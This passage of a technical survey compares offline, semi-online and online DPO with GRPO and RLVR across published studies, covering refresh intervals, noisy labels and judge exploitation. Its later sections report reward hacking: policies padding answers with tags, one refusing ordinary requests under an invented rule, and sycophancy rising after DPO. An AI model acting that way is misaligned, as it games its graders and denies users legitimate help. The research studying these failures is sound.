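The team also tried online DPO, starting from a model already trained with offline DPO. They labelled the new samples with a reward model trained first on public preference pairs and then on pairs of mathematics answers. After 200,000 samples on mathematics problems, the model had improved little or not at all on GSM8K and had got worse on MATH. The team did not pursue this further, so the result is weak evidence against online DPO in general.

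Online DPO and RLVR both train on fresh samples, but RLVR improved GSM8K and MATH scores in Lambert and colleagues' experiments. The two methods use different losses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Another experiment suggests that the grader matters, because adding the reward model's scores to the program's rewards in PPO gave worse GSM8K results than using the program alone. Fresh samples may therefore do little for mathematics if a reward model can't distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones.

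### Qwen2.5 and Llama 4

Qwen2.5, released two months before Tülu 3, also used offline DPO before online reinforcement learning, in its case with GRPO. But the Qwen team divided the goals between the two stages almost the opposite way. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the offline stage covered reasoning, factual accuracy and instruction-following, and the online stage covered qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness.

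The Qwen team divided the goals this way because it trusted the reward model that scored the online answers to detect subtle differences in quality, but not to judge reasoning. The team could construct and check the training data for the offline stage beforehand. Lambert and colleagues could make the opposite choice because a program scored their online samples. How a developer divides the goals between the two stages therefore depends partly on what can grade new answers reliably.

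In April 2025, Meta changed the order for Llama 4 to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO, according to its announcement, quoted in the online notes *llama 4*. Meta's reason was that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects the published details of these models, gives the same order. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta also removed the half of its training examples that other Llama models predicted most easily.

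Like iterative DPO, reinforcement learning can miss good answers that the model rarely writes, and it will miss more of them if the model's answers are less varied. Putting DPO last avoids this problem, but DPO may then damage what the model has just learned from reinforcement learning. The largest Tülu model's MATH score fell after DPO, which suggests that this can happen. Keeping the final stage light should reduce the risk. Meta gave no figures for the effect of the order.

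### A test with and without DPO in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI kept DPO before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, released in late 2025. It had used the same three stages for OLMo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the RLVR stage was consistently effective across model sizes. However, by 2025 most open projects training models to reason at length left out preference training, and DeepSeek-R1 had made reinforcement learning the main stage.

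In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO was still worth including. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and DPO versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning. They used a modified GRPO on mathematics, coding and instruction-following problems, and on chat prompts, for which a language model scored the responses. The average covers ten benchmarks, three of which appear in the table.

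| Training | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the SFT model's score by 2.6 points, and after both models went through RLVR, the one with DPO still scored 2.2 points higher than the one without it. The gains from the two stages were therefore mostly additive, which is better evidence for including DPO than Tülu 3's stage-by-stage scores.

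The DPO version's lead varied with the task. It kept its advantage on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did not improve scores. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that the training targeted directly, the two versions ended about level. Ettinger and colleagues say that the SFT version never overtook the DPO version, but their table shows the SFT version slightly ahead on IFEval and on a set of logic puzzles. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps this small mean little.

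Longer reinforcement learning might also have narrowed the difference. The 32-billion-parameter version trained for 2,300 steps and was still improving when the team ran out of computing time. The test did not include DPO after RLVR, so it doesn't show whether Meta's order would have worked better.

Olmo 3 only partly fits the usual division of goals. In the reasoning model above, DPO lowered the IFEval score and RLVR raised it, so reinforcement learning taught precise instruction-following. The 32-billion-parameter version trained to answer without long reasoning fits the division better. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RLVR. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with RLVR, so reinforcement learning undid over a third of DPO's improvement in chat.

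### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Olmo 3's preference data for reasoning is unusually simple. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning, following earlier work by Scott Geng and colleagues, because the training signal comes from the difference in quality between the two answers.

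They compared DPO with further SFT, starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 across the benchmarks. SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO with the same answers as the chosen responses raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the further SFT failed because these answers were weaker than the examples already used for SFT. This explanation is uncertain, since Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

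The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the best DPO policy helps explain how a comparison can teach more than imitation. With β = 1, it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution. Suppose that the policy and the strong model both make a certain mistake in 10% of solutions, and the weak model makes it in 60%. Imitating the strong model leaves the rate at 10%. DPO gives

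- solutions with the mistake a weight of (0.10 / 0.60) × 0.10 ≈ 0.017;
- solutions without it a weight of (0.90 / 0.40) × 0.90 ≈ 2.03.

After rescaling, the policy makes the mistake in only about 0.8% of solutions. If the policy had written the rejected answers, the ratio would be 1 and the rate would stay at 10%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the example shows how a weak model's answers can be more useful than the policy's own.

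Further tests on the version without long reasoning also suggest that contrast is important. For all the new judged pairs in the table, a pool of models wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 rated them.

| Preference data | Average |
| --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs, mostly from strong models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
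| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the answers did not help until the team deliberately made the rejected answers worse. Ettinger and colleagues believe the chosen and rejected answers had been too similar, which under Pan and colleagues' theory leaves DPO with no signal to learn from. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little. The final gain from combining the data, a 2.8-point lead over the Qwen pairs alone, needs some caution because about two-thirds of it came from one reasoning benchmark.

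These results show that DPO does not require on-policy data. Olmo generated neither answer in the Qwen pairs, and the dataset stayed fixed, yet DPO improved the model after imitation no longer could.

The Qwen pairs may still have been fairly close to what Olmo would write, because many of its SFT examples came from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from the Qwen team. Xu and colleagues found that DPO worked far better on programs the model had not written if it had first learned to write similar ones, and the same may apply here. Ettinger and colleagues did not compare the Qwen pairs with pairs Olmo had written, so on-policy pairs might have done better still, especially if a checker had labelled them.

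On AlpacaEval and the logic puzzles, scores rose until the model had trained on roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs from the fixed dataset, after which more data either did not help or lowered them. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems kept improving for longer. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### How DPO changes the reinforcement learning that follows

A DPO stage can help reinforcement learning by making correct answers more common. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer receives the same reward. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, at least one of eight answers will be correct 34% of the time. If DPO raises the success rate to 20%, that figure rises to 83%. The effect reverses on easy problems, where a better model often gets every answer right. Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that their 7-billion-parameter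 reasoning model already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

Lambert and colleagues measured how the starting model affects PPO training on GSM8K. PPO reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the run from the SFT model ended with a larger KL divergence from its starting point. The stronger starting model usually led to better results on test problems. Larger divergence also tended to accompany lower average scores across other benchmarks, so a good starting point may help preserve other abilities.

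Meta was concerned that DPO would leave too little variety for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's DPO model did have lower entropy than the SFT model, concentrating its probability on fewer possible next tokens. But it was also more likely to solve AIME problems in at least one of K attempts (pass@K), and this advantage lasted up to 32 attempts, the most the team tested. Reinforcement learning needs variety that produces correct solutions, and DPO made the model more likely to find them even though it reduced variety overall.

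This is evidence against the idea that DPO always over-constrains a model, but it covers one model, one kind of preference data and one type of problem. It doesn't show that Meta was wrong about Llama 4, whose DPO data may have had a different effect.

The model that performs best after DPO is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones, so training on Olmo 3's preference pairs also made its answers longer. For the version without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model then improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and ended with a better result. They suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit when the 7-billion-parameter model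 was trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may also leave DPO's side effects in place. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high after RLVR. Training only on the pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, which needed no judge, produced a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged pairs, a drawback that the benchmark averages did not reflect.

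## How often the training samples need refreshing

If refreshing the generating model occasionally works nearly as well as refreshing it at every step, semi-online DPO would let a developer keep most of the benefit of fresh samples while still generating answers in large batches.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how often the samples need refreshing in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied s, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the samples. Training is fully online at s = 1 and offline when s is infinite.

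### From offline to online in one experiment

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, the researchers used problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program checked each final answer. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For open-ended chat, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

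Offline DPO also used the starting model's own answers, labelled by the same checker or reward model. Its data was therefore on-policy when training began, so this is a fairer test of offline training than one that uses other models' answers.

The researchers ran GRPO only at s = 1. PPO can reuse slightly old samples because it corrects for changes in each token's probability, but the proof behind this correction assumes a separate advantage for each token. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the proof doesn't apply.

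The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, and two chat scores. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
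| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, refreshing the model every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the small differences among the semi-online, online and GRPO scores mean little. With 64 problems in a batch, the model trained on about 6,400 problems between refreshes at the 100-step interval. Dong and colleagues used 20,000 prompts in each round of iterative DPO, only about three times as many, so semi-online and iterative DPO are more alike than their names imply. Lanchantin and colleagues tested no interval longer than 100 steps except never refreshing at all, so the point at which old samples start to hurt performance is unknown.

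On AlpacaEval 2, moving from offline DPO to s = 10 added 28.4 points, and moving from s = 10 to fully online DPO added only 1.5 more. Most of the gain therefore came from refreshing the model at all, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffled samples did no harm. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less, with online DPO ahead by 7.9 points.

The researchers used two judges for each chat test, and three of the four combinations showed this pattern. In the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, s = 10 closed only about 40% of the gap between offline and online DPO, and GRPO did best. So the evidence that infrequent refreshes are enough is less consistent for chat than for mathematics.

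In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also replaced the reference model at each refresh, whereas offline DPO kept the original. Replacing the reference weakens the KL penalty, which may account for some of their gain over offline DPO. In the chat runs, every method kept the original reference, and the gap between offline and online training was still large.

Replacing the reference may also help explain why DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics. At s = 1, the reference always equals the current policy, so DPO gives every pair the same weight and pushes its two answers equally hard in opposite directions. GRPO does the same when it has one correct and one incorrect answer, because their rewards of 1 and 0 are equally far from the average. In practice, GRPO used eight answers per problem, and increasing this to 12 did not help.

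### Training on mathematics and chat together

Most of these runs trained the model on only one kind of task. Lanchantin and colleagues also used online DPO to train on both kinds, either together or in sequence. GPT-4o was the judge for the AlpacaEval 2 scores here.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
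| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

When the model was trained on mathematics first and chat last, its mathematics score fell well below its starting value of 47.4. Fresh samples did not prevent this, because they were all answers to chat prompts. Training on both tasks together preserved nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone.

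### Sources of instability

DPO training often diverged suddenly in these experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by changing epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus epsilon. If a gradient stays at 10^−6, the update is about 99% of the learning rate when epsilon is 10^−8, but about 1% when epsilon is 10^−4. A larger epsilon therefore shrinks updates where the gradient is close to zero and may be mostly noise. It also slows learning, though a higher learning rate can compensate. The researchers used 10^−4 for mathematics and 10^−8 for chat.

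When the reference model stayed fixed during online training on mathematics, the trained model's answers became extremely short and its performance fell. Its short answers had at first been correct more often than its long ones, which probably led training to shorten them further. Faster training also made this collapse more likely. When the reference changed along with the generating model, answers gradually became longer instead. This is surprising, since a fixed reference should do more to keep the trained model near its starting point.

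In chat, answers tended to grow longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, a form of reward hacking. The researchers therefore adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no fall, but the researchers measured entropy on the generated answers, which in that run all came from the starting model, so the trained model's entropy may have fallen too. Adding a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less in the chat runs.

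Refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked for mathematics but made chat training too unstable. One pass through the small chat set took only about 32 steps, so the model would have seen every prompt about three times between refreshes. The two tasks also used different optimiser settings, so the best interval for one training run may not suit another.

Three changes to the loss brought no clear benefit on mathematics:

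- Adding the SFT term that Pang and colleagues had found so useful made no difference, probably because the chosen answers lost little probability in these runs.
- Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did no better than using one random pair.
- Combining the DPO and GRPO losses did no better than using DPO alone.

### Generating answers while training continues

In fully online training, each batch of answers can be generated only after the model has been updated, and the next update can't start until those answers are ready. With s = 10, the same copy of the model generates the answers for ten steps, so many machines can produce them in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow with s, but they did not report how much time this saved.

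Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much time online DPO saves when generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs. In this setup, the policy always trains on answers from one step earlier. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it took 38% less time than running generation and training in turn, and both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. With a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, training time fell from 218 minutes to 129, and accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 52.2% when the two ran in turn.

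They also tested longer delays on summaries of Reddit posts, generating between 1 and 64 batches of answers at a time and making one update per batch. PPO did best when every batch was fresh, but its performance dropped as the samples aged. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Old samples reduced performance less in larger policies. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO came close to its best result even with 64 batches, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' results with a larger model.

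Generation and training rarely take the same amount of time, so some GPUs may still sit idle. When training was slower, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare generation time to write four answers per prompt instead of two, then trained on the best and worst. The model reached the same win rate in about half as many steps, but ended up further from the SFT model.

*CoRe* (2026) describes a video-search system that is retrained every week. Its developers use semi-online training with a pairwise loss because they need each cycle to finish quickly. Pairwise training also needs fewer gradient calculations than GRPO, since it uses only some of the generated answers. *CoRe* reports that the developers' experience agrees with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap to on-policy training. This is useful evidence from a working product, but less informative than a controlled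 comparison.

### Why GRPO needs fresher samples

GRPO seems to tolerate old samples much less well than DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models on mathematics, using GRPO without additional correction for old samples. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward dropped suddenly and severely. Both models gave the same results.

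| Steps between refreshes | Learning rate 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−7 | 10^−7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable |
| 32 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. This makes sense because the learning rate affects how far the policy moves between refreshes. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest stable learning rate.

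The runs that collapsed did so after 32 steps at a learning rate of 10^−6 and after 320 steps at 10^−7, whatever the refresh interval. A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, so an unstable setting may look safe in a short trial.

Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^−6. In their run with s = 100, the interval multiplied by the learning rate was about 30 times as large as the smallest product at which Song, Xu and colleagues saw a collapse. This DPO result does not show that uncorrected GRPO could use the same interval.

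The limit also varies between set-ups. In *PipelineRL* (2025), conventional reinforcement learning remained stable with up to 32 steps per refresh at a learning rate of 10^−6. Multiplying those two numbers gives ten times the smallest product at which training collapsed in the earlier experiments. Song, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the limit for each model, then checking the chosen settings over a full-length run.

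When GRPO trains on old samples, errors can build up from one step to the next. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that successive updates normally point in almost unrelated directions, but start to point the same way when the samples are old. The paper's correction shrinks the part of an update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the overlap is too large. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 53.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks with fresh samples, 48.0% with samples 16 steps old, and 53.7% with those old samples and the correction.

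Correcting for a sample's age can itself cause problems. The usual correction weights an answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has become just 1% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few answers with very large weights can dominate an update. GRPO usually applies its weights token by token and clips them, which limits the problem but makes the correction less accurate. Huang and colleagues instead lower the learning rate when a few answers dominate, and change the baseline used to calculate advantages. Their method stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

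The DPO loss has no importance weights, because it never uses the probability of an answer under the model that wrote it. This may be one reason it handles old samples better. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that the contrast between two answers also matters, because imitating the better of two samples was less robust to old samples than online DPO.

Results from a newer method give some support to the first explanation. In the derivation of DPO, an answer's reward minus β times its log-ratio is the same for every answer to a prompt when the policy is optimal. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, train the policy to reduce differences in this quantity within a group of answers, without weighting answers by their age. Their method maintained its accuracy on mathematics as the refresh interval grew from 8 to 128 steps, while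 GRPO's declined.

This method also scored an average of 46.6 across five benchmarks when the reference model was updated during training, compared with 33.0 when it was fixed. Together with the collapse in answer length that Lanchantin and colleagues found, this suggests that updating the reference can matter as much as updating the samples, at least in mathematics.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that another simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding while using fewer samples. GRPO's need for fresh answers therefore comes partly from a weakness in its loss, and not all reinforcement learning methods share it.

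### Refresh intervals in large training runs

The largest published test of slightly old samples used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared two ways of organising the work:

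- The generating model writes a large batch of answers, and the training program divides it into several updates.
- Generation never stops, and the generating model receives new weights after every update, even halfway through an answer. Training pauses if it gets too many steps ahead.

Both methods approached similar final performance, but continuous generation needed less compute to get there because fewer GPUs sat idle. Khatri and colleagues found that a maximum lead of eight steps worked best, and used this limit in a 100,000-GPU-hour run that remained stable for 7,400 steps. Their recipe caps the weights on old samples and includes several other changes to GRPO, so its stability doesn't contradict the collapses in simpler versions. The run shows that slightly old samples can work at large scale, but it did not test semi-online DPO or intervals as long as 100 steps.

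A sample's age depends on more than the refresh interval. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the model is writing an answer from those made while the finished answer waits for training. If generation outpaces training, finished answers can accumulate and become outdated even when the generating model receives new weights often. The proposed system rejects some of these answers and reached its best performance sooner than both ordinary asynchronous training and training that waited for every batch.

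Developers also choose different limits for different tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight Chinese model, describes entirely on-policy training for mathematics, science and coding problems. For longer tasks, such as fixing software or searching the web, waiting for the slowest attempts would have left many GPUs idle, so generation and training ran at the same time. The generating model received new weights after a fixed number of updates, and training ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a stricter limit for its asynchronous GRPO runs, which discarded any sample more than one training step old.

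## How online training fails, and the case for staying offline

Fresh samples keep the training data close to what the model now writes, but they don't update the reward model or AI judge that labels them. If that scorer learned from older answers, training can lead the model towards answers that the scorer misjudges. DPO then treats the mistaken scores as correct labels, and the model trained on them writes the next batch of answers.

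### How errors carry over between rounds

Suppose a reward model scores answers 0.2 points too high whenever they sound confident. If a developer samples eight answers to each prompt and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, confident answers will rank first more often than their quality justifies, and the trained model will write more of them.

Replacing the reference model compounds the error. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e², or about 7.4, in the ideal case. If the trained policy becomes the next reference and the reward model keeps making the same mistake, the factor grows to about 55 after two rounds and 400 after three. Correcting the reward model after the first round stops the growth but leaves the factor of 7.4 in the reference. If the SFT model had stayed the reference, the correction would have removed the error from the target.

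The result is the over-optimisation described earlier. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that larger reward models and more preference data reduce it but don't eliminate it. Offline DPO can over-optimise too, but it doesn't add newly mislabelled answers to its own training data.

### Noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of offline and iterative DPO after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. For iterative DPO, they fitted the preference model to the noisy pairs and then used it to label the new answers. The table gives the same average win rates as the earlier comparison.

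| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O (offline) | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still scored higher than plain offline DPO. But three offline methods that soften or correct the labels did better, scoring between 55.0% and 59.6%.

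When 45% of the labels are flipped, they contain very little information. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, the noisy labels favour it only 53% of the time. Offline DPO won 52% of comparisons with the SFT model, so it had learned almost nothing. Iterative DPO won only 17%, so it had made the model much worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference model, which became less accurate while iterative DPO kept treating its predictions as definite labels.

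Real labels are seldom this bad. Two labellers who each made random mistakes 16% of the time would agree about 73% of the time, the rate Ouyang and colleagues reported. The 30% column is therefore probably closer to ordinary human data, though still pessimistic.

Random mistakes alone also don't seem to cause a collapse this severe. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds, replacing the reference model each time. They labelled the new pairs with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, then flipped a share of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's.

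| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

When half the labels were wrong, they contained no information, yet the policy ended up only slightly worse than the SFT model. The flips were independent, so their effects largely cancelled out. A preference model fitted to noisy data can instead make the same mistake on every similar answer, and those mistakes add up, so they may do more harm than a larger number of random ones. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw much more damage, though the two studies also used different models and settings.

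Even 10% noise made performance peak in the second round. On prompts from another dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round. Fu and Xue blame the reference model, which inherits each round's mistakes. Their method, TPMM-DPO, builds the next reference by averaging the parameters of the policies so far, using preference data to learn how much each policy should count. With 10% noise, this raised the final win rate to 68.4%, while an equal average raised it to 63.7%.

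The merged reference also helped when there was no noise, so it does more than protect against bad labels. It may work partly by keeping the reference closer to the starting model. The simplest way to do that is to keep the SFT model as the reference throughout, as Dong, Guo and their colleagues did, but Fu and Xue don't report how the merged reference compares with a fixed SFT reference.

### The same judge online and offline

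Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a very small model as the judge. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on human comparisons, then had it label pairs for larger models. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the judge's confidence:

confidence = 2σ(score gap) − 1

In the earlier train example, the pair with a gap of 2.3 would get a weight of 0.82 and the pair with a gap of 0.1 would get 0.05, so doubtful labels have little effect on training. This method often worked better offline than training on human labels for the same pairs.

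The researchers then used the same judge to label new answers from a 3-billion-parameter model during online training. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the SFT model's.

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CW-DPO, offline | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| CW-DPO, online | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Online DPO with a ready-made reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

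Online CW-DPO produced worse summaries than the SFT model. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the judge had been trained only on answers in the dataset and the policy's new answers differed from both the chosen and the rejected ones. Weighting by confidence made little difference online, possibly because a judge's confidence is also unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

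The ready-made reward model was also small, with about 0.5 billion parameters, yet online DPO with this scorer did best of all. Elsewhere in the same paper, offline CW-DPO with a model of the same size scores lower, at 73.3% and 62.7%. The results are therefore a reason to avoid online training only when the judge is unreliable.

### Whether retraining the reward model helps

An obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as Anthropic and Meta did in 2022 and 2023. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. It trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers and supplied the true scores.

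Each round of retraining narrowed the gap between the learned reward and the true one. When the policy moved very far from the SFT model, its true score turned negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every training setup the researchers tried.

The arrangement mattered a good deal:

- **Preference data.** Training the reward model on the pairs from every round worked best. Using only the latest pairs, or a sample of constant size, was cheaper but less effective.
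- **Older reward models.** Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models did about as well as using the newest one alone, although score averaging improved with larger reward models.
- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model.

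The last result suggests a risk for iterative DPO, which usually continues from the previous round's weights. Restarting discards useful learning along with the mistakes. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement over the rounds, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. The experiment used PPO on very small models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to DPO.

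It also assumed that the new labels came from the true reward. If an AI judge with a fixed bias supplies the labels instead, retraining brings the reward model closer to that judge and does not correct the bias.

### How policies exploit a judge

Wolf and colleagues give the bias towards long answers, described earlier, as a common example. In Fu and Xue's experiment with 10% noise, the length-controlled win rate fell from 28.7% to 23.4% in the third round of ordinary iterative DPO.

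Formatting can also inflate a judge model's scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded solutions to GSM8K problems. The judge was given the correct answer, but its scores still rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had started to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty and a penalty on large gradients each limited the problem.

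More capable judges don't necessarily prevent reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. The policies trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring all learned to hack the reward. Larger judges of this kind delayed the hacking, but neither a KL penalty nor detailed marking criteria prevented it.

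Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to work much better. The policies they trained also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, with the largest gains after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one such policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and assert that the refusal was correct. It did this in every answer they read.

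That policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Useless answers had scored highly with the judge used in training, with the stronger judge and on the public benchmark. Rewriting the stronger judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it from working.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. On a fixed set of answers, a non-reasoning judge with marking criteria scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet training with the two kinds of judge produced very different policies. The answers in such tests have not been optimised against the judge, whereas training pushes the policy towards answers the judge gets wrong.

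These policies were trained with GRPO, but online DPO has the same risk because it also trains on whatever the judge prefers. With online DPO, the problem could take longer to appear or take a different form.

### What people can still check

People who label the pairs see the model's latest answers. Meta's Llama 3 annotators compared models from successive rounds, so they would probably have noticed an obvious new fault. When an AI judge labels the pairs, a fault can spread through several rounds before anyone reads an affected answer. A second AI judge offers limited protection, as the Arena-Hard result shows.

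Reading even a small sample of the answers helps. Dong and colleagues' recipe generates 160,000 answers per round. A person who reads 300 of them at random, about 0.2%, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one with a fault that affects 1% of answers. Reading the highest-scoring answers as well would help to find tricks that the judge rewards. But the reader still has to recognise the fault, which is easy with an absurd refusal and much harder with a plausible false claim or flattery.

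Developers can also screen judges for weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit. It covers tricks that earlier work already described, so this kind of screening could miss a new one. People would still need to read samples during training and have the authority to stop it or replace the judge.

### The case for a fixed dataset

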